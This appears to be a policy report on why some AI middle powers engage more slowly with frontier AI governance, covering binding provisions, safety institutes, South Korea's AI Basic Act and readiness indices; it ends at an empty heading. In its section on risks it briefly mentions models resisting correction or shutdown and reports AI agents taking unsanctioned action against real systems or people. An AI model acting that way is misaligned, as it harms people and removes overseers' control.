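# Why some middle powers engage more slowly than others with frontier AI governance

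## Which countries are middle powers, and what they can govern

Frontier AI governance is the rules, institutions and international agreements that governments use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models. Other governments have to manage technology that foreign firms design, train and update, and analysts now call the more influential of these governments AI "middle powers". Middle powers differ widely in how much they do to govern frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found binding rules that bear on general-purpose AI in only ten of the twenty jurisdictions it examined.

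### Frontier models and where they come from

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies build their own products on it. The same model may answer a bank's customers, write software for a start-up and summarise files for a court. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines these models as ones that learn from large amounts of data, display "significant generality" and can serve as a component of many other systems. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI once better ones overtake it, even though it can remain general-purpose.

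Legislators need a fixed threshold, and some have based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 reserves the term "frontier model" for those above 10²⁶, ten times the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why training compute has become a less reliable measure of capability since the EU drafted its law. At that time, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now make substantial gains from later training stages and from data generated by other models, and the rules often don't count the compute used for these.

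Development of notable AI models is concentrated in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and 5 from South Korean ones, with one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The Stanford HAI website now lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, as the underlying database keeps growing. Curators judge whether a model is notable by its historical significance and citations as well as its performance, so South Korea's five models do not make it a frontier country.

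Companies built more than nine in ten of these models, and companies need capital. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than three quarters of it in California, and $12.4 billion into AI in China (The Next Web, 2026). Private money cannot be the whole explanation, since Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with far less of it. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) found that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Computing capacity also matters, and the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Middle powers tend to be short of several inputs at once. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, lists talent, data, raw materials and chips among them.

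The risks spread beyond the countries where developers are based. Training determines much of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits the result. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever people have access to the model. The same is true of help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking ability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

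### Three ways to define a middle power

Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, used a version of the term "middle power" for states strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, still found no agreed definition, threshold or list of middle powers.

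Some analysts define middle powers by material strength, chiefly population and GDP. The G20 group of large economies, without the United States and China, is a convenient shorthand because most of the remaining members qualify. Several of them would rather not be called middle powers. India expects to become a great power, and France and the United Kingdom, both former great powers, keep their permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

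Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, instead identifies middle powers by their diplomatic behaviour. He says a middle power cannot impose its preferences on the world, or even its own region, but has the diplomatic means to have an impact in particular fields and a record of creative leadership in them. It must also be independent, or in his phrase "nobody's deputy sheriff".

Writers on AI now mostly define middle powers by position. Chatham House defines them as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, applies the term to the most advanced economies outside those two. Schwab and colleagues do not require a middle power to be wealthy. They define it as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose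 market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how others deploy them and what developers must demonstrate. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) identifies a smaller group, "technological swing states", which combine technical capacity with room to deal with both superpowers. Its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

France is the hardest case for a definition by position, because Mistral AI trains and releases general-purpose models there. Schwab and colleagues still count France as a middle power, since outside estimates put Mistral's training compute below the Californian threshold as of 30 July 2026. That classification may soon be outdated, because on 6 October Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model yet, with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails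 some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China. It scored 38 on the firm's index, while at least five Chinese models scored higher, with a top score of 46. France therefore remains behind the frontier in capability, whatever the compute estimate for the new model turns out to be.

Canada's Cohere raises a similar doubt. The Toronto company builds AI for businesses and governments, and it also falls below the compute line. In April 2026 it agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Observer's *Aidan Gomez's Cohere Acquires Germany's Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026) presented the deal as an attempt to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese giants. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reported, while the deal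 still awaited regulatory approval, that the merged firm is to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. If such a firm reached the frontier, it would be unclear which country hosted it.

Kenya does not qualify as a middle power by any test of material strength. It is outside the G20, and it ranks last of the twenty on a composite score that Schwab and colleagues built from economic weight, defence, computing and resources, diplomacy and AI institutions (3.42, against 8.15 for France). They include it because its legislators are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in the sample, and because neighbours copy the rules of regional leaders. Taiwan has no seat in the G20 or the United Nations, so there is little multilateral diplomacy to judge it by. Yet it makes and enforces its own AI rules, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.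 Taiwan therefore has leverage as a supplier, while most other middle powers have it as buyers. The EU is not a state, but it is a formal member of the G20 and passed the best-known AI law. Comparisons between the EU and France or Germany have to account for the fact that EU law applies directly in both countries.

To explain why some governments move more slowly than others, it is better to define middle powers by their position. Requiring a record of creative diplomacy would exclude the slow governments we want to explain, and using the G20 list would exclude nine of the twenty jurisdictions, including Singapore, Switzerland and Israel. In the rest of this report, a middle power is therefore a country or bloc that hosts no frontier AI developer but has enough market, regional or diplomatic weight to affect how people use and govern the models.

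This choice leaves out the many small or poor states that are affected by the same models but have little influence. It sets no threshold for "enough", so membership at the lower edge is a matter of judgment. It also groups rich countries with poor ones, and close allies of Washington with non-aligned states, although those differences may explain a good deal about how quickly countries engage. The upper edge is also unclear. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and the data table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it under the United Kingdom. Britain counts as a middle power only if DeepMind is classified by the location of its parent company, Google, in California.

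### What a state without a frontier developer can do

A middle power cannot license the company that trains a frontier model or tax it as the company's home government could. It can regulate use and market access, require reports of serious incidents, choose which AI products it buys, fund research, negotiate with other governments, and test models.

Rules on use apply to parties within the state's jurisdiction, such as an agency that deploys a chatbot, a platform that carries AI-generated video, or a bank that relies on a model and already answers to a financial supervisor. Market-access rules go further by setting conditions that foreign developers must meet to sell in a market. The EU does this through the AI Act, and its AI Office can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions. The threat of exclusion works only if the developer wants to keep those customers, so it gives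 a bloc of 27 countries far more leverage than it gives Kenya or Chile.

A government can require local firms to report serious AI incidents, even when the model's developer is abroad. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treats an incident as serious if it involves, among other things, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious violation of human rights. Many governments already run reporting channels for bank fraud, cyberattacks or data breaches, and can extend them to AI.

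Governments are also large customers. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, Germany plans to act as an anchor customer for the merged company and to favour "sovereign" AI in public procurement, meaning systems whose users keep control of their own data and infrastructure. Germany's aim is independence from foreign suppliers, but a ministry could also use its purchasing power for safety by buying only models that had passed stated tests.

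A middle power can fund research without another government's consent, and Britain and Canada have agreed to share computing resources for safety research. Negotiation, however, depends heavily on other governments' consent. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that the UK wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Burnham plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, but President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein the technology in. The UN is another venue. Its Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers, released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's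 Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues for linking the panel with the national bodies that test models.

### Safety institutes and the summits

Those bodies, the AI safety institutes, are government-backed technical organisations that test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without power to regulate. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes three kinds of work that inform one another: research into how models behave and fail, tests of models (ideally before release), and guidance for government and industry. How deeply an institute can test a model depends on its access. Staff with ordinary customer access can give a finished model questions and tasks, while "white-box" access also lets them examine its inner workings. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the EU's AI Office as different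 in kind because its safety unit sits inside a regulator with a legal right to information.

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network to connect the institutes. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members, but in September the United States announced that Kenya would take the final place. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members did not need to have an institute, and France,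 Kenya and Australia joined before announcing one.

The American and British institutes, and later the network itself, then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a pivot away from safety. The British institute became the AI Security Institute. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to priorities that had evolved with the technology.

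The network's work since then has been technical. Early in 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* looked ahead to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February. Later that year, members met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document, covering topics such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities. The document is for outside evaluators, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as advice.

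Even a strong institute depends on the developer, and on the developer's government, for access to an unreleased model. In autumn 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, the best-funded body of its kind, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the decision in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Open-weight models are easier to examine because their developers publish the trained parameters for download. An institute anywhere can run them on its own computers without permission, but only once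 everyone else can run them too.

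## What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

A government has to ask for access to test an unreleased foreign model, but it can write rules without anyone's permission. Engagement here means whatever a state does about frontier AI risk, including rules, institutions, spending, technical work and diplomacy. A country that does a good deal of one may do very little of another. Rules are the easiest to compare because governments usually publish them.

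The number of AI documents a government issues and the range of topics they cover are both poor guides to legal force. A ministry can issue a dozen documents that oblige nobody to do anything, and one short strategy paper can touch on every part of the subject. A provision is binding if it is in force and legally enforceable against the people or firms it covers. Lawyers call the rest soft law, meaning guidance, codes and frameworks that create no enforceable duty.

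Most trackers of AI policy measure activity by listing each country's laws and strategies. Schwab and colleagues instead examined individual provisions, each roughly one section of a law or guideline, and recorded whom each provision addresses and what happens to those who ignore it. Their data make it possible to examine volume, breadth and force separately.

### The sample and the coding

The study covers the EU and nineteen governments: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues chose them to represent nine regional groupings and to fit the languages their team could read, then used their composite score to check that the sample spanned a wide range. They also mapped some rules below the national level, in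 New South Wales, the Emirate of Dubai and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data-protection law.

Five researchers worked from official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and ministry guidance, not summaries or news reports. To enter the dataset, a document had to be published by 30 July 2026 and either define general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class, such as generative AI, or contain working rules aimed at risks specific to such models. Loss of human control over a system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks.

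This filter excludes much ordinary AI law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, is excluded because it covers AI systems in general. Eight jurisdictions in the sample negotiated or signed it but get no credit for doing so. A country with strict rules on automated decisions could also score zero.

The researchers then looked for provisions in four areas, ordered from when a harm can be foreseen to when it happens. Systemic risk assessment covers duties to look for dangers to a whole sector or society. Evaluation and verification covers tests of what a model does and checks on what others claim about it. The prohibitions area also includes the monitoring needed to detect a breach. Serious incident reporting covers duties to notify someone after grave harm has occurred, using the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

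The team also recorded "confirmed absences", but only after searching every class of source for a jurisdiction and finding no provision in the area. An outside expert reviewed each jurisdiction's results. These absences are the dataset's most useful feature for studying slow governments, since most inventories do not show whether a country has no rule or nobody has checked. The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, though a better-resourced search could still overturn some of the absences.

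### Volume, breadth and force

The 382 provisions come from 101 documents. Only 85 provisions (22 percent) are binding. Another 181 are recommendations, and more than half of those are backed only by the issuing body's authority to publish them.

The jurisdictions seem to do much better on breadth, as sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen. Germany reaches three only when EU law is counted, and Taiwan has evaluation rules according to one of the paper's tables but none according to its text. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, including France and Germany through EU law. But some have only one provision in an area. South Korea and Kenya each have one on incident reporting, and India and Singapore each have one on systemic risk. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil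 have more than one provision in every area.

The breadth figures also include bills that parliaments have not passed. Chile appears in three areas because of one bill, and Nigeria in two. Kenya appears in all four with a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill in committee, but it has no binding rules.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, South Africa and, at the federal level, the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' only two binding provisions belong to the Dubai financial centre. The French and German governments have added only soft law and strategy, but the AI Act subjects a company in Paris or Berlin to far more binding law than one in Tokyo.

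Five countries show how little the measures have to do with one another. The figures are from Schwab and colleagues.

| Country | Documents | Provisions | Areas covered (of four) | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 4 | 12 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Japan and South Korea have the same number of documents and the same breadth. Japan has more provisions, but none are binding, while half of South Korea's are. India has almost twice as many documents as South Korea but only one binding provision. Ranking these countries by number of documents would therefore produce a different list of laggards than ranking them by binding law.

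### Who holds the binding rules, and whom they reach

Four jurisdictions hold 64 of the 85 binding provisions: the EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and the Dubai financial centre share the other 21.

Only the EU's rules bind a model's developer at every stage. Under the AI Act, a company whose model carries systemic risk must assess and test the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can fine the company. Much of the detail is voluntary, because the most specific instructions are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which applies only to companies that have signed it.

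Brazil has eighteen provisions, a surprising total for a country whose main AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. They come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. One resolution, from the council that governs the courts, requires audits of the AI that judges and clerks use, and requires a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event in the judiciary. Another, from the electoral court, applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither resolution places a duty on the company that trained the model.

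The twelve British provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on a model's provider. Australia has 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the binding ones apply only within particular sectors. Its online safety standard, for example, binds the supplier of an internet service.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation. Six are binding, and 90 allow the party being tested to run the test itself. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability (something a system must not be able to do), and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The difference matters for prevention because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can act against a use only after someone has misused the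 model.

Serious incident reporting is the weakest area. Ten jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. The rest have 27 provisions between them, 19 of which set no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a deadline and a penalty, two from the EU and one from the Brazilian courts. Outside the EU, no model provider had a binding duty to report a serious incident when the mapping closed.

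The most likely reason for this pattern is that governments extended laws they already had. Criminal codes already covered sexual imagery, electoral courts supervised campaign material, and online safety regulators had powers over platforms, so governments could add AI by amending existing law. Most countries had no earlier law on which to base a duty for foreign developers to show that their models cannot help build a weapon, and the study found only one prohibition in that field. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents do not define general-purpose AI, which makes sense if their drafters were thinking about conduct rather than models. Schwab and colleagues offer the reliance on existing institutions as a hypothesis for others to test.

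### Six legal architectures

Totals also hide how a country has arranged its rules. Some rules are horizontal, which means that they are about AI wherever people use it. Sectoral rules govern one field, such as finance or elections, and deal with AI inside it. About a quarter of the documents in the study are sectoral. Schwab and colleagues distinguish six arrangements:

- **Anchored.** South Korea has one horizontal statute, with a decree and guidance beneath it.
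- **Inherited.** France takes its whole binding layer from the EU and adds soft law and strategy.
- **Distributed.** The United Kingdom has no horizontal AI statute and spreads its governance over sixteen documents, twelve of them soft law or non-binding papers.
- **Announced.** Kenya has published a national strategy and is still waiting for the law that would give it force.
- **Sectoral-binding.** Taiwan has two sectoral statutes in force, and a horizontal framework for classifying AI risks that does not bind.
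- **Proposal-only.** Chile has one horizontal bill and nothing else.

Several countries fit these patterns only loosely. Brazil has a stalled bill, like Kenya, but it already has three binding sectoral instruments. Singapore is close to the British model, though one of its three binding instruments is horizontal. Switzerland has a single document in the dataset, which expert reviewers attribute to its reliance on EU law.

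"Slow" describes a different situation under each of these arrangements. Chile's government proposed a horizontal law with demanding duties in 2024, but the legislature has not passed it. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they expected the bill to go no further in its present form. One recalled that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and both said that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. According to a Canadian expert, Canada is not trying to pass a horizontal law because it prioritises commercialising AI and therefore prefers sectoral rules.

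A sectoral route can be quick, because a financial supervisor can write to the banks it already oversees without waiting for parliament. But the duty to report covers only the kinds of events the older regime was designed for, so even a serious model failure may go unreported if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea is the only country in the sample to have imposed binding duties on model providers through its own law. Its Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, dates from January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an Enforcement Decree that supplies the details.

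The law covers "AI business operators", which include both Korean and foreign companies that develop models or build services on them. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the draft Decree required a company without a Korean office to name a domestic representative if it passed any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months, or 10 billion won a year in revenue from AI services. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

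An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI. Providers of generative AI have to label its output. Operators of "high-impact" AI have further duties because of the fields in which it is used, which include public services and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. "High-performance" AI is defined instead by the power of the model. A system can be both high-impact and high-performance, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and its operator then has to meet both sets of requirements.

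The Korean law's high-performance AI category is the part that concerns frontier models. A model qualifies only if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, employs state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU's threshold is lower and creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a company can try to rebut. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would thus be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category. When the Korean law took effect, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that only a very limited set of advanced models would meet its criteria.

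Under Article 32, the operator of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as help with weapons or loss of control.

It is less clear whether the Act requires anyone to test the model. Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 as a binding evaluation duty on developers in the body of their paper, but they write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The abstract is probably right, because in the list of articles published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification" and the safety obligation is in Article 32.

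South Korea's penalties are modest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of that size. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to name a domestic representative, and disobeying a ministerial order to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting a risk assessment is not on the list, so a company would apparently be fined for it only after disobeying such an order. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the obligations themselves but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

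Critics have attacked the law from opposite sides. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called its definitions too broad and its compute threshold blunt, and objected that firms would have to report on process when regulators should look at performance. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* called the law too weak. Both complaints can be right, because the Act requires paperwork from many ordinary services but provides few ways to punish a frontier developer.

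The most obvious gap is in incident reporting. Article 32 requires operators to monitor for incidents and respond to them, but neither the Act nor the Decree created a channel for reporting them to the government. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in the financial regulator's voluntary AI guidelines, which ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident could grow into a systemic risk. The guidelines set no penalty for failing to report.

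To fill this gap, the ministry consulted in the summer of 2026 on a binding notice that would implement Article 32. In *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry to wait. According to BSA, the draft would give an operator 24 hours from learning of an incident to report it, a further seven days to describe its first response, and fifteen days from the first report to explain the cause, the damage and the plan to prevent a repeat.

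BSA objected that the draft leaves "risk" and "safety incident" too vague, so companies might have to report trivial errors. It also objected that the 24-hour deadline is much shorter than comparable deadlines abroad. The EU generally allows fifteen days for serious incidents with high-risk systems, and two to ten days for the most serious. California also allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The objection to the definitions has some merit, since Korea's constitution protects a long list of rights and a company could not easily tell which infringements count. The objection to the deadline is weaker, because a company would at first only have to report that something had happened.

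BSA also argued that a working group convened by the ministry in March 2026 is still reviewing the Act and is likely to consider whether training compute is the right test. If the ministry adopts the notice anyway, South Korea will become the first jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU to require model providers to report serious incidents. South Korea has the most developed law of its own in the sample, but it is still deciding what that law requires and when to enforce it.

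### Japan, where soft law works like an order

Japan has no binding law in this field, and it is the hardest test for a measure based on such law. All 25 of its provisions come from four soft-law documents and a strategy, so it ranks with Chile and Nigeria on legal force.

Its guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI, revised in June 2026, sets requirements for testing and conformity assessment that suppliers must meet to get a contract. The check sheets that accompany a purchase require one check before the system goes into use and another after any major update of the model. The requirements do not formally apply to firms that do not sell to the state.

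In practice, companies may face pressure beyond what the law requires. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The government issued this as guidance that no court could have enforced and named no company, but everyone understood which one it meant.

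Like Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Chile have used soft law to govern AI. The UAE's central bank published non-binding AI guidance for financial firms, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell customers that they are AI.

These cases weaken any claim that companies can do as they like in the ten jurisdictions without binding provisions, but they do not show that Japan constrains companies as much as the EU does. The account of Japanese practice comes from one interview, and the telecommunications example concerns an industry that has dealt with the same ministries for decades. This kind of compliance depends on a company expecting to need the ministry's goodwill again. A Japanese telecoms operator clearly expects this,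 but an American AI developer with customers worldwide may not, and the study provides no evidence either way.

South Korea shows the opposite gap between form and practice. It has a binding statute but has promised not to fine anyone for now. A binding provision is a reasonable sign that a country has gone further than one with only a strategy, but relying on it can overstate or understate what countries do in practice. Correcting these errors takes interviews or a record of enforcement.

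### What the counts leave out

Schwab and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random. So although ten of the twenty have no binding rules, this does not show that half of all middle powers have none.

The method also favours the EU, because the researchers based their definitions and their four areas on the AI Act, the OECD's work on incidents and a G7 code for advanced AI. The EU's strong result partly reflects that choice. The researchers tried to reduce the bias by accepting looser definitions than the EU's, but this meant that documents about generative AI might have skewed the findings towards rules for users. The main pattern remained when they removed the twelve documents that had qualified only because they covered generative AI.

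The data contain nothing on defence or national security. Many AI laws exempt them, and governments often keep the relevant rules secret, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. A government whose main concern about frontier AI is military could be very active and still not appear in the data.

The coding may contain errors. The team relied on machine translation for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and an AI model proposed the coding for most provisions before a researcher checked it. The confusion over Korea's Article 30 suggests that the checks did not catch everything. The counts will also soon be out of date, because bills are pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

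Two further omissions matter most for explaining why countries differ. The dataset records that a body has a mandate but not whether it has the staff, money or skill to carry it out. It also records what documents require but not what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone files or reads the reports. South Africa, the only jurisdiction with nothing in any of the four areas, is the clearest example. In April 2026 the government withdrew the one document that might have counted, a draft national policy, and nothing had replaced it by the end of July. The dataset cannot show whether officials lacked money, staff or expert advice, had more urgent business, or preferred to wait.

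## Other measures of engagement, and what comparison can explain

South Africa looks much more active when engagement is measured by diplomacy. In September 2026 its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, joined a group of leaders calling for international control of frontier AI. No South Korean leader was on the first list of signatories, although South Korea has the most developed domestic law in Schwab and colleagues' sample. South Korea therefore ranks well ahead of South Africa on binding provisions but behind it on signatures. Measures of technical preparation, such as the ability to test models, can produce yet another ranking.

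### A readiness assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Zeng's institutions, the conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as European groups such as SaferAI. Because China is one of the countries rated, the criteria deserve a close reading. The study publishes them in full and gives no country an overall score or rank.

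The ratings are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an official channel for reporting AI incidents. For each indicator, a fixed rule converts the answers into one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. Countries in tiers S and A have what the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions counted only if they existed by 31 August 2026. For indicators of practice, the researchers also looked for records of action since January 2024, so a country could not get credit for a rule it never used.

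Institutions and organisation did best of the six areas, with 51 percent of ratings (49 of 96) in the top two tiers. Technical safety and evaluation had 34 percent (33 of 96). Both areas have four indicators. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating AI standards, eleven for safety research, and only five for controlling deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system. Incident reporting was also weak, with six countries in the top tiers. Schwab and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method, so the finding probably does not depend on how either team coded its sources.

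World Internet Conference researchers attribute uneven progress in safety research and testing to the need for specialist teams, tools and steady investment. The indicators also explain part of it, because several technical questions credit a country for its companies' work, such as a developer's published tests of its own model. The United States and China, both in the sample, can pass these questions through their AI industries. A middle power with an active government may still rate poorly because no local company trains advanced models.

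The sample has thirteen high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and a combined group of three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Readiness was highest in the high-income group. The other two groups were well below it and had similar overall levels, although the poorest group was weaker in technical safety. Because that group is so small, a single rating moves its share of top ratings by eight percentage points in an area with four indicators, compared with two points for the high-income group. The researchers also found that countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths, and concluded that income does not fully explain the differences.

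The indicator most closely related to funding is hard to interpret. Its title combines "resource investment, willingness to govern, and implementation capacity" with the organisation of government, and only seven countries reached its top two tiers. To reach tier A, a government needs a permanent AI governance body or post, mandatory rules for its own use of AI, and one of four other items: a dedicated budget, a public register of government AI systems, training for civil servants, or a published audit. A government can therefore reach tier A without a dedicated budget, and even a large budget doesn't qualify it if it has no rules for its own departments.

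The researchers judged willingness partly by funding, so a low tier does not show whether ministers lacked money or chose to spend it on something else. The team recorded dedicated budgets and safety research funding separately, but published results only for the combined indicators.

The assessment requires less legal force than Schwab and colleagues did. A country reaches tier B if it has a bill before parliament or a law that promotes AI without creating obligations. If a regulator has also investigated a particular AI product, the country rises to tier A. Japan has a promotion law, so it could share a tier with South Korea, even though only South Korea has binding provisions on general-purpose AI.

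### Why general readiness is a poor substitute

General indices of AI readiness cover many more countries, but they don't measure engagement with frontier AI governance. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, which rates how prepared governments are to use AI. *Australia Talks a Perfect Game on AI* (2026), a student data project at RMIT University in Melbourne, reports some of the index's 2025 figures. The United States ranked first, France second, the United Kingdom third, Germany sixth, Singapore seventh and Australia ninth. Australia scored 100 out of 100 for policy vision but only 40.81 for computing capacity, compared with 90.92 for the United States.

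A country can rise in such an index without doing anything about frontier risk, because new data centres and a more mature AI industry raise its score even if nobody tests the models that run in them. France is in second place with no binding provision of its own on general-purpose AI. Australia is seven places lower, yet it has more provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Higher scores could even go with looser rules, since a government that wants to attract AI companies has a reason both to build computing capacity and to avoid strict regulation.

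The student project also compares income per head with AI infrastructure in seven countries. Australia is rich but has weak infrastructure, and the project concludes that the cause is its priorities, not a lack of money. The comparison does not establish this, because a rich country may still have a small budget for one purpose, and one unusual case among seven is not enough to show the cause. Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns data centres and the AI industry, so it does not show whether Australia neglects safety for the same reason.

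These indices are more useful for measuring possible causes of engagement than engagement itself. Computing capacity, for example, may help a government run its own model tests. Researchers could check whether countries with more capacity do more testing, but only if they haven't already counted that capacity as engagement.

### The Call for Control and its signatories

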